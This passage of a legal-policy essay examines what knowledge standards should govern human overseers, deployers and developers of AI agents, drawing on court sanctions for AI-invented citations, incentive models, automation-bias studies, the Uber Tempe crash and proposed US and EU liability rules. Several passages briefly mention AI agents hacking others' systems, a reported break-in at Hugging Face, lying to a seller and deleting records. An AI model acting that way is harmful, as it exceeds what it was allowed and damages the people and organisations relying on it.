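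| English order to pay the costs that a lawyer's conduct wasted | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct |
| English finding of contempt of court | The lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true |

The two Rule 11 standards differ because of procedure. If an opponent seeks a sanction, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw the filing. The lawyer doesn't get that time if the judge raises the issue, so the federal appeals court for New York requires a more culpable state of mind in those cases.

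That rule applied in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first widely publicised case of its kind. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions on AI-invented material, lists it under ChatGPT and fabricated case law. Roberto Mata had sued an airline over an injury on a flight. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and another signed the filing without checking the cases. When the airline's lawyers said they could not find several of them, Judge Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they filed text that ChatGPT had generated. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith by making false statements and consciously avoiding signs that the cases were fake. He fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and said that things would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem early.

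The lawyers' first mistake was careless, but the finding of bad faith depended heavily on what they did after being warned. An overseer's conduct after a warning could matter in the same way.

The leading English ruling, *Ayinde* (2025), dealt with two claims together. In one, a homeless man's claim against a London council, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases. In the other, an £89 million claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and compared this to checking a trainee's work.

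The court found enough evidence to start contempt proceedings against the barrister but decided not to, partly because her supervisors might have failed her. It referred both lawyers to their professional regulators instead. It also warned managing partners and heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers work) that judges would in future ask what they had done to prevent such mistakes.

Lawyers are held to a demanding standard because courts rely on their signatures, a careless filing wastes the opponent's and the judge's time, and it is easy to check whether a case exists. They still need to check when they use a specialist product. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found AI tools made for legal research hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. It also describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires lawyers to verify that the authorities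 they cite exist.

### What the rising count shows about deterrence

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison hoped that publicity about *Mata* would deter other lawyers, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he admitted that this had been naive. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that Damien Charlotin's database had recorded an estimated 712 decisions involving AI hallucinations by late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put the total at 1,545 by 4 June 2026. By 10 October it was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software company that checked the database.

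Courts have also imposed larger penalties. In March 2026, a federal appeals court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each over briefs with more than two dozen false or misleading citations. A month earlier, another appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and suggested that the penalty would have been lighter if she had been more candid. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama federal judge removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them. The judge reasoned that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers, because there were so many similar cases to cite.

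But the number of cases cannot show that by itself. Suppose that lawyers file 100,000 documents written with AI in one year, that 1% contain an invented case, and that courts catch half of those. That makes 500 decisions. The next year, lawyers file 400,000, but they are more careful and only 0.5% contain one. If courts still catch half, there will be 1,000 decisions. The count has doubled although each document is half as likely to contain an invented case.

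To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know how many filings used AI, how many of them contained invented cases and how many of those the courts noticed. Opponents and judges now know to look for fake cases, so they may catch more. The database also includes people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose. A study of US cases by Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, excluded them to focus on lawyers.

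The 2026 totals also look less alarming as a rate. The database grew by about 5.3 decisions a day from late December to early June, and by about 5.0 a day from then to October. If lawyers' use of AI grew over the year, the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases may have fallen. But the slowdown is small, and it could also be because judges became less likely to write a decision about each incident. The count does prove that sanctions have not eliminated the problem.

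### Which features carry over to AI agents

The three standards partly reflect how much control each person has, what they can be expected to understand and how much time they have to check. Overseers of AI agents vary on all of these.

| Person | Control | Expertise | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military commander | Can give orders and punish disobedience | Trained in the use of force, though perhaps not in AI | From months of planning to seconds in combat |
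| Director | Can set policy and replace managers, but rarely sees individual actions | General knowledge of business | A few meetings a year |
| Lawyer filing a document | Can refuse to sign | Trained to find and read cases | Often minutes for each case |
| Overseer approving each action | Can refuse any request | Varies | As long as she needs, if her queue allows |
| Overseer watching a running agent | Can stop only later steps | Varies | Often seconds |

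Control matters most, because it is unfair to blame someone for what she could not prevent. An overseer may have more control over an agent than a commander has over soldiers, since she may be able to switch it off or remove its access to a database. But if the stop button works only after the current step finishes, she cannot stop a deletion already running. Murphy's objection in *Yamashita* also applies to employers. A deployer that gives an overseer 400 requests a shift has reduced her control, so it should not blame her for lacking it.

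An overseer's expertise should affect which mistakes count against her. Any lawyer can check whether a case exists, and an overseer can usually check who owns a folder before she approves its deletion. Far fewer people can tell whether an agent's code contains a hidden defect, as the Python experiment showed. The lawyers' standard therefore works well for checks with a definite answer, but not for difficult judgements about an agent's work.

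Overseers should not all be treated like lawyers, mainly because some have too little time to examine each decision. An overseer who approves a few important actions a day in a field she knows can fairly be expected to take reasonable care over each one. Someone responsible for 10,000 automated decisions a day is more like a director, because she cannot examine them all and has to rely on samples and reports. She should answer for having no working monitoring system or for ignoring its warnings, but a single missed error would be little evidence of poor oversight. The directors' standard would be too lenient where an agent could kill people or destroy something irreplaceable. In those cases, the person in charge should have to slow the agent down until someone has time to check its actions.

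## How each standard changes the incentive to look

A knowledge standard can change an overseer's behaviour before any harm occurs, because it affects what she gains or loses by reading the next request carefully. Economists study such effects by assuming that people choose whichever option leaves them best off. Real overseers are less calculating, and many read carefully because they care about the work. The assumption still helps predict whether each standard encourages or discourages careful reading, and experiments give some idea of how closely people's behaviour matches the prediction.

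### One overseer's day

The figures in this example are invented. An overseer reviews 300 requests a day from an AI agent, and one in 1,000 is harmful. If she spends 10 seconds on each, she catches 30% of the harmful ones. If she spends 60 seconds, she catches 80%, but the extra 250 minutes a day cost her $250. Half of the harms she misses come to light. Each time the law holds her responsible for one, she pays a sanction, S, which could be a fine, damages or a lost bonus.

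The example assumes that she bears the cost of her own time, as she would if she earned a fixed amount per request. An overseer on an hourly wage is paid for the extra minutes, but she may still have reason to hurry if her manager wants the queue cleared by five o'clock.

On an average day, 0.3 harmful requests reach her. The number of missed harms that come to light is:

At 10 seconds each: 0.3 × 70% × 50% = 0.105 a day

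At 60 seconds each: 0.3 × 20% × 50% = 0.03 a day

The table shows what she can expect to pay under each standard. It assumes that she refuses any harmful request she notices, and that a court would regard 60 seconds as reasonable care and 10 seconds as a gross departure from it.

| Standard | Expected sanctions per day at 10 seconds | Expected sanctions per day at 60 seconds | Sanction that makes the slower pace worthwhile |
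|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | None | None | No sanction is large enough |
| Recklessness, if she is unaware of the risk | None | None | No sanction is large enough |
| Recklessness, if she is aware of the risk | 0.105 × S | None | More than about $2,380 |
| Reasonable care | 0.105 × S | None | More than about $2,380 |
| Strict liability | 0.105 × S | 0.03 × S | More than about $3,330 |

### Standards that reward ignorance

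Under a standard of actual knowledge, an overseer owes nothing whether she notices a harmful request and refuses it or approves it without noticing. Careful reading therefore costs her $250 a day and saves her no sanctions, so she has no legal reason to spend even ten seconds looking. A sanction of $1 million would not change this, because her chance of paying it is zero as long as she doesn't look.

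Reading a request can also expose her to liability. If she opens it and misses the danger, the log will show that she opened it, and a court may wrongly conclude that she understood it. Suppose this happens in 10% of the cases that come to light after careful reading. With a sanction of $100,000, her expected penalty would be $300 a day if she read carefully (0.03 cases a day × 10% × $100,000) and nothing if she approved everything unread. A heavier sanction would then make her less willing to read. The doctrine of wilful blindness would rarely remove this difference.

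A recklessness standard gives her a different reason to stay ignorant. Suppose her employer circulates a report on the agent's past mistakes, and the sanction for recklessness is $5,000. If she reads the report and continues at 10 seconds a request, she can expect to pay $525 a day in sanctions, so it would be cheaper to slow down and lose $250 of time. If she never opens the report, she may be able to keep the faster pace and pay nothing. Learning about the risk therefore costs her $250 a day. For the same reason, she might avoid a seeded test that would show her how many harmful requests she misses.

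Once an overseer is aware of the risk, however, a recklessness standard gives her the same incentive to look as a reasonable care standard. A deployer could create this awareness by telling overseers how often the agent causes harm and how much they miss at their usual pace. An overseer who has discussed her own test results with her manager cannot easily say that the danger never occurred to her.

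### Why a stricter rule can have less effect

Under the reasonable-care rule, the overseer who reads for 60 seconds owes nothing, even for the 20% of harmful requests she still misses, so slowing down saves her the whole expected sanction of 0.105 × S. Under strict liability she still pays for the harms she misses, so slowing down saves her only 0.075 × S. A sanction of $3,000 would therefore make her read carefully under reasonable care, where slowing down would save her $315, but not under strict liability, where it would save her $225.

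This advantage depends on how a court treats causation. Careful reading would have caught 50 of every 70 harmful requests she misses at the faster pace, or a 71% chance for each one. A court that asks whether care would probably have prevented the harm would therefore hold her liable for all 70. If the court instead reduced the damages to reflect that chance, the reasonable care standard would also need a sanction of more than $3,330.

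Strict liability has advantages of its own. Nobody has to decide how many seconds are reasonable, and the overseer gains from any cheaper way of catching harm, such as reading the riskiest requests first. Extra reading is worth her while as long as:

harm rate × share that comes to light × S × rise in catch rate > cost of the extra time

Suppose a second minute on each request would raise the overseer's catch rate from 80% to 85% and cost $1 per request. It would be worthwhile only if the sanction exceeded $40,000. At $50,000, she would spend two minutes on each of her 300 daily requests, or ten hours a day. Under a reasonable-care standard, she would stop at 60 seconds however large the sanction was. That is the right amount of review if the court has chosen the right level of care, but too little if it has set the level too low.

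Neither rule works well if the sanction only equals the harm. Careful reading prevents 0.15 harms a day, so by the Hand formula it is worth its $250 daily cost if each harm costs more than about $1,670. If each harm costs $2,000, the overseer should read carefully. But a $2,000 sanction would not make her do so under either rule, because half of her misses are never discovered.

### When the sanction or the standard is out of reach

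If only 5% of missed harms came to light, the sanctions needed would be ten times as large, at about $23,800 for reasonable care and $33,300 for strict liability. If harmful requests were also ten times rarer, the sanctions would exceed $238,000 and $333,000. Few overseers could pay that much. Bauer cites work by the economists Shavell (1986) and Summers (1983) on people who cannot pay for the harm they do. In that work, liability is effectively limited to what a claimant can collect. Awards above that amount add no further incentive.

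Deployers can often do more by finding missed harms than by increasing sanctions. In the original example, if audits uncovered every missed harm instead of half, the sanctions needed would fall to about $1,190 and $1,670. An employer could plausibly impose sanctions that size through a bonus scheme.

The required level of care must also be achievable. If a regulator required ten minutes for each request, 300 requests would take 50 hours a day. The overseer would breach the rule whatever she did, so it would work like strict liability. With a sanction of $5,000, she could read each request for 60 seconds and still expect to pay $150 a day. We should expect some people in that position to refuse the work or resign, and others to only appear to comply, for example by leaving each request open in a background window for ten minutes. An inspector may not notice. Bauer points out that regulators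 can observe whether a deployer has assigned and trained an overseer, but that these procedures are a poor guide to whether she can actually overrule the system.

The most doubtful assumption in the model is that more time improves detection. In earlier experiments, making people respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets. If 60 seconds raised the catch rate only from 30% to 40%, strict liability would need a sanction of about $16,700 to make the overseer slow down. A regulator could still get her to spend the time by punishing haste itself, but each harm prevented would cost about $8,300 in reading time. A deployer should therefore measure how much an extra minute improves detection before requiring it.

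### Whether accountability makes people check

Experiments on accountability test a related idea, that people check more carefully when they expect to explain themselves to someone. Much of the research on automation used flight simulators. In *Automation*, Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 among those without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92, although they knew the aid could be wrong and their gauges were always accurate. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid still performed better.

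*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a machine without checking readily available contrary evidence from people who follow it despite knowing of such evidence. It considers the failure to check plausibly negligent. A student who never checked the gauges was unaware of any contradiction, so only an objective standard would give her a reason to check them.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether accountability would reduce automation bias. They made some students answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, others for narrower goals such as speed, and told a control group that they were not accountable. Those answerable for overall performance or accuracy were less prone to automation bias. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a smaller experiment in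 which 52 students had to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not accountable for their performance.

Professionals may be harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant difference when they varied whether airline pilots had to account for their performance on simulated flights. But in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), they reported that both students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, so it may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. If so, a legal standard might add little for the best overseers, and the deployer's choice of people would matter more.

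These studies were also short. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) noted that nobody knew how long the effect of accountability lasts, and that in earlier experiments the researcher had been in the room. Wilkins had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and earned different scores, though Wilkins did not consider the results conclusive. An overseer works for months or years and may never meet anyone who asks her to explain an approval.

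### Answering for the process or the result

The kind of accountability also matters. *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they could not guess and who cared more about how they decided than about the result. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." He added that, for accountability to help, people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

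Reasonable care resembles accountability for process because it depends on what the overseer did, while strict liability resembles accountability for results. On this evidence, reasonable care should produce better thinking. But a lawsuit does not meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions very well. It comes only after harm, so the overseer can guess that the court will think she should have refused, and by then she has an approval to defend. A deployer would meet the conditions better by regularly asking overseers to explain randomly selected decisions, including refusals and approvals that caused no trouble.

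The evidence for judging people by process also has gaps. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, reports benefits in experiments but identifies blind spots in that research. A workplace process can be pointless, and an overseer who answers only for following it has no reason to say so. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis warns that accountability "is no panacea" and calls for carefully controlled field trials before organisations rely on it. No comparable trial has assigned different legal standards to overseers of AI agents.

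The closest large experiment with AI output, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), tested the effect of a reward. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. The researchers offered half of them a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect.

This is only weak evidence against financial incentives, because someone with an average chance of winning could expect to gain less than eight pence. But the results also suggest a limit to what any incentive can do, because participants caught 82% of simple slips such as confused digits and only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A larger reward or penalty might persuade people to look longer at a table they don't understand, but it would not teach them the rules. The people who took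 longest overall missed fewer errors after adjusting for age, attitudes to AI and other factors, but without those adjustments the correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero.

### Choosing not to know

The model predicts that people will avoid information that could make them responsible. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* explains a simple game, published by Dana, Weber and Kuang in 2007, that economists have used to test a version of this prediction. One player chose either to take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or to take $5 and leave the stranger $5. When players could see these amounts, 74% chose the equal split.

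In another version, players knew only their own payments. The $6 option was equally likely to leave the stranger $1 or $5, and players could click a button to find out which, at no cost. Many did not click, and fewer chose fairly. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the finding with a double-blind design. In a later replication, *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, about two-thirds of players chose not to find out. When players knew nothing about the other player's politics, hiding the information raised the share of selfish choices by about 21 percentage points.

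The average effect is smaller but substantial. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided easily obtainable information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower when people could avoid this information than when they were given it.

An unread request resembles the hidden payment, since the details are one click away and the harm would fall on someone else. The players had no legal reason to stay ignorant, and a standard of actual knowledge would give overseers one in addition to the reasons the players had. The comparison is imperfect because players knew there was a 50% chance that the option paying them more would hurt the stranger, whereas an overseer usually expects the next request to be harmless.

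People may also stay ignorant for reasons other than wanting an excuse. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* found that 22.5% of participants ignored information when dividing money between themselves and a charity. The share was 20.4% when their own money was not affected but they still had to choose between fairness and efficiency, and 13.5% when there was nothing to trade off. Some of these people may have disliked hard choices or not bothered to click. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* is a counterexample. It suggests that people may need no excuse to maximise bribes if they do not see doing so as a serious breach of a social norm. By the same reasoning, overseers in an office where everyone approves requests unread may feel no need for an excuse.

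AI agents give people another way to distance themselves from wrongdoing. According to *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), Köbis and colleagues found in 2025 that people asked for more dishonest behaviour when they could give a machine a general goal or training examples than when they had to instruct each action. The machines also carried out fully unethical instructions more often than human delegates did. A user who tells an agent to "get the best price" doesn't have to ask whether it lied to the seller. If she is liable only when she knew about the lie, she has a reason to keep her instructions vague.

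A deployer can design the approval screen to make it harder for an overseer to stay ignorant. In the games, people behaved more fairly when the consequences were shown from the start. An approval screen could likewise show "40,000 live customer records, no backup" in large type beside the button, instead of behind a link. The overseer might still not read it, but she would have to overlook the warning rather than just not open a link.

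### Refusing too much

An overseer can also avoid responsibility for harm by refusing requests. If refusing had no consequences for her, her best response to strict liability would be to refuse all 300 requests. Her employer would soon replace her if she did that, so she is more likely to refuse whole classes of request that look risky.

Suppose 30 of the 300 requests would delete something, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. If she refuses all 30 and approves the rest unread, she catches as many harmful requests as she would by reading all 300 for 60 seconds each, and she saves five hours. Nearly all of the 30 are harmless, so her employer loses the work they would have done. Careful reading becomes cheaper for her only if each needless refusal costs her at least about $10, assuming that careful reading produces no needless refusals.

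Penalizing an overseer for missed harms makes her more likely to treat a request as harmful, but not necessarily better at telling which requests are. Similarly, doctors practicing defensive medicine order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) surveys related distortions in government.

Reasonable care creates less pressure to over-block, because an overseer who reads a request properly can approve it without fear of being held liable for an honest mistake. But if she cannot tell what a court will require, or expects any harmful approval to look careless in hindsight, refusing is safer for her. A standard of actual knowledge creates the least pressure, since she isn't liable for dangers she hasn't noticed. This is an advantage where needless refusals are dangerous, for example if an agent is trying to restart a hospital's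 failed computer system.

Fear of blame can also make people approve too much. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, a 2026 article on European psychiatry, suggests that clinicians who worry about defending their decisions may defer more to AI output, though it acknowledges that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited. A psychiatrist who wrongly overrides a risk score has to explain why she ignored it, but if she follows a score that is wrong, she can blame the software. An overseer who wants to protect herself will refuse or approve depending on which mistake is easier to defend.

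Small changes to the task can shift the balance too. Beck and colleagues required some participants to type in the correct value whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. Those participants accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. However, more than half of the figures used to score them were wrong. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same extra work would prevent many more needless refusals, but it would also let through some of the harmful requests. If the agent can do serious damage, a deployer that wants written reasons should require them for risky approvals as well as for refusals, because requiring them only for refusals gives a tired overseer a reason to click "approve".

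## Dividing responsibility among overseer, deployer and developer

An overseer, her employer and the company that built the agent can all contribute to the same harm, and the law can apply a different standard to each. In the best-known case so far, which involved a car, prosecutors charged only the person sitting in it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the collision.

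The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded what the drivers were doing, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which in Arizona requires criminal negligence. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

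Endangerment is the lesser crime because it doesn't require a death, but it requires a more culpable state of mind. Arizona defines it as recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. Prosecutors had first accused Vasquez of failing to notice a risk, but she pleaded guilty to consciously disregarding one. The plea is weak evidence of what she was thinking, since defendants accept such bargains largely for the sentence. Her lawyers had said that she was only listening to the programme on her phone and was looking at work messages. If that was true, messages from her employer were drawing her attention away from the road.

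### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Much of the public blame went to the pilots.

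Elish was concerned with people who are blamed for events they had little control over. Vasquez only partly fits that description. She had a steering wheel and a brake, Tempe police concluded that she could have stopped in time if she had been watching the road, and Uber was paying her to watch it. Nobody can stay fully alert for a whole shift, but she could have avoided looking at her phones. An overseer who approves a deletion request without opening it is in much the same position.

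But this reply only shows that Vasquez deserved some of the blame. Uber's managers had time to think, and their decisions affected every car in the fleet. A deployer of AI agents makes similar decisions when it drops a second reviewer, switches off an automated check that causes delays, or never looks at how its overseers work. Punishing Vasquez gave other safety drivers a reason to watch the road, but it didn't give Uber one to put the second person back in the car.

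### What the EU requires of organisations

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the developer must build oversight measures into a high-risk system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose competent, trained overseers with authority and to support them, but it doesn't mention time. A deployer could give an expert full authority but only 72 seconds for each request and still meet these requirements, unless a regulator reads "support" to include a manageable workload. A drafter who borrows this wording should state that requirement explicitly.

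The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. It normally requires the kind of duplication that Uber removed, so two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 also sets a knowledge standard for deployers, who must suspend and report a high-risk system if they have "reason to consider" that its normal use may present a serious enough risk. That test is objective, so a deployer that ignored the evidence could not defend itself by saying it never concluded that there was such a risk. Fines for breaching either article can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and regulators must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent when setting the amount.

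These duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they cover only systems on the Act's high-risk lists, such as those that select job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. They would usually not cover an agent that tidies a company's cloud storage.

Fines also do not compensate injured people. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help them sue. If a claimant proved that a deployer had broken a duty such as monitoring the system, a court could, in some circumstances, have presumed that this fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

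A revised Product Liability Directive is still due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes software developers liable for defective products without proof of fault. But only individuals can claim, and it covers lost data only if they did not use the data for professional purposes. If an agent deleted a company's customer records, the company would have to rely on its contract or a negligence claim.

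### What a company knows

A company acts through many people, and each of them may know only part of a danger. Suppose one engineer knows that an agent can write to the live database, another knows that it sometimes confuses folder names, and a manager knows that overseers approve most requests unread. Anyone who knew all three facts would expect trouble, but no one at the company knows all three.

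Some American courts have added such facts together. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time using several cheques for smaller amounts. The bank was required to report withdrawals of that size but did not. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so.

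Other courts have refused to go so far. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected this approach in a case about false claims for government money, partly because it let in a loose form of constructive knowledge that the statute did not allow. A good argument for that view is that three people who each know one harmless-looking fact have not chosen to take a risk, and neither has their employer. The company did not put the facts together, which is a failure of care. An objective standard covers this failure directly, because the test is what a reasonably organised company would have worked out.

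British law has an offence of this kind for deaths. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach, but prosecutors do not have to show that any one manager knew of the danger. Juries may consider the organisation's attitudes and accepted practices, such as a habit of clearing the queue whatever the risk. The offence applies only to organisations, so prosecutors who want to punish an individual must prove a separate crime.

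AI agents also raise the question of whether a company knows what is in its agent's records. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI system as an employee if a company controls it and benefits from what it does. The system's conduct would then count as the company's. Since an AI system has no state of mind, Diamantis proposes inferring a guilty one from patterns.

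Tech Policy Press calls this an elegant repair but prefers a new offence, partly because a company's guilt under the proposal would not depend on how good its safeguards were. The problem is clearest for knowledge. If whatever an agent records counts as known to the company, OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face break-in from the first minute, before any human could have stopped it. A company whose monitoring caught its agent within seconds would also count as having known. Such a rule amounts to strict liability, and a legislature that wants strict liability would do better to enact it explicitly.

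To measure what it knows as a company, a deployer could send realistic test warnings to its staff and record how many reach someone with the power to stop the agent, and how quickly. If 18 out of 20 arrive within an hour, a claim that senior staff had not heard about a real problem after a week would be surprising. If only two arrive, the claim may be true, but the company will have been careless about finding out. The results would not prove what anyone knew on a particular day, but they would be better evidence for a court than the company's organisation chart.

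### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The most direct attempt to set separate standards for operators and developers is the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026. According to Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill aims to ensure that "AI agent operators and developers are held liable for hacking incidents". The liability would be criminal and civil, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill had not become law by early December.

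Press accounts disagree about what each group must have known. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), which described the plan just before the announcement, reported that AI companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The Chinese-language article *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) instead reported that operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to adopt reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) similarly reported that developers would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

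These are journalists' summaries, and lawyers should not treat any of them as the wording of the bill. Suppose a company lets an agent maintain its servers even though the agent has twice probed other people's systems, and the agent then breaks into one. The table shows how the differences between the summaries could change the result, depending on which verb "knowingly" and "recklessly" modify.

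| Possible test for operators | What a prosecutor must prove | Likely result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knows that the agent will cause damage | The company was practically certain of the damage | Not guilty, because two earlier incidents do not make a third certain |
| The operator knowingly runs the agent and is reckless about the damage | The company was aware of a substantial risk and had no good reason to take it | Guilty, unless it had taken sensible precautions |
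| The operator knowingly runs an agent that behaves recklessly | The agent was reckless | Unclear, because an agent has no awareness for a court to examine |

The second version is the most workable. It would also fill the gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the bill would amend, by no longer requiring prosecutors to prove that someone intended the access. A drafter can avoid the confusion by writing a separate clause for each element: running the agent, the lack of permission, and the damage.

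The words "should have known" may make little difference in the developers' test as 葉 reports it. Leading developers measure their models' hacking ability and publish the results, so most of them actually know. Their liability would depend almost entirely on whether their safeguards were reasonable. The phrase matters more for developers that do no testing, because a standard of actual knowledge would protect them.

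It is also a low threshold for a crime. 葉 reports that Murphy wants executives to face possible prison sentences. Even the Model Penal Code's version of negligence requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. Unless the bill does too, an engineer could be prosecuted for an ordinary error of judgement about safeguards. A legislature could solve this by using the lower threshold for damages and fines on companies but requiring recklessness for prison sentences.

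It is right to give operators a more lenient test than developers if "operator" means an individual overseer. The developer has months to test an agent and can see its failures across thousands of customers, while the overseer may have a minute and one screen. But "operator" could also mean the deployer. A hospital that gives one nurse 400 of an agent's requests to review in a shift would then get the same protection as the nurse, even though the hospital set that workload. As the previous section explained, a recklessness standard would also give the hospital a reason not to study the agent's record.

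Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, has a similar definition problem. The Senate Judiciary Committee's text defines a deployer as a person who "uses or operates" an AI system for their own use or for use by a third party. This clearly covers a company, but it may also cover an employee who operates the agent for her employer. The EU's definition avoids most of this doubt by referring to the person or body under whose authority the system is used. A statute on AI agents needs to define at least three roles, with the overseer separate from the deployer.

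### Making developers liable without fault

Some lawmakers and researchers would hold developers liable regardless of what they knew. Trump administration officials have also called for liability instead of new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The same article cites Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who fears that an agent could commit what would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), another law professor, Ryan Calo, thought that courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers without new legislation, at least if they saw AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to prove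 negligence, and nobody has settled what reasonable AI safety practice is.

Proposals to change this differ in who would pay and for what. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers, and Stanciuc reports that reasonable care would not be a defence. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), covers only the largest models and the worst disasters. LawAI, a legal research organisation, would also hold some deployers liable. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports that Paul Ohm, who testified at Hawley's hearing, would do the same. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, combines strict liability with negligence, as the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) explains.

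| Proposal | Who would be liable without fault | For what |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Harm that their agents cause |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |
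| LawAI | Developers and some deployers | Attacks on critical infrastructure, and harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Ohm | Developers and deployers | Serious physical injury or death connected to an AI cyber incident |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers | Harm from a defect that makes the system unreasonably dangerous |

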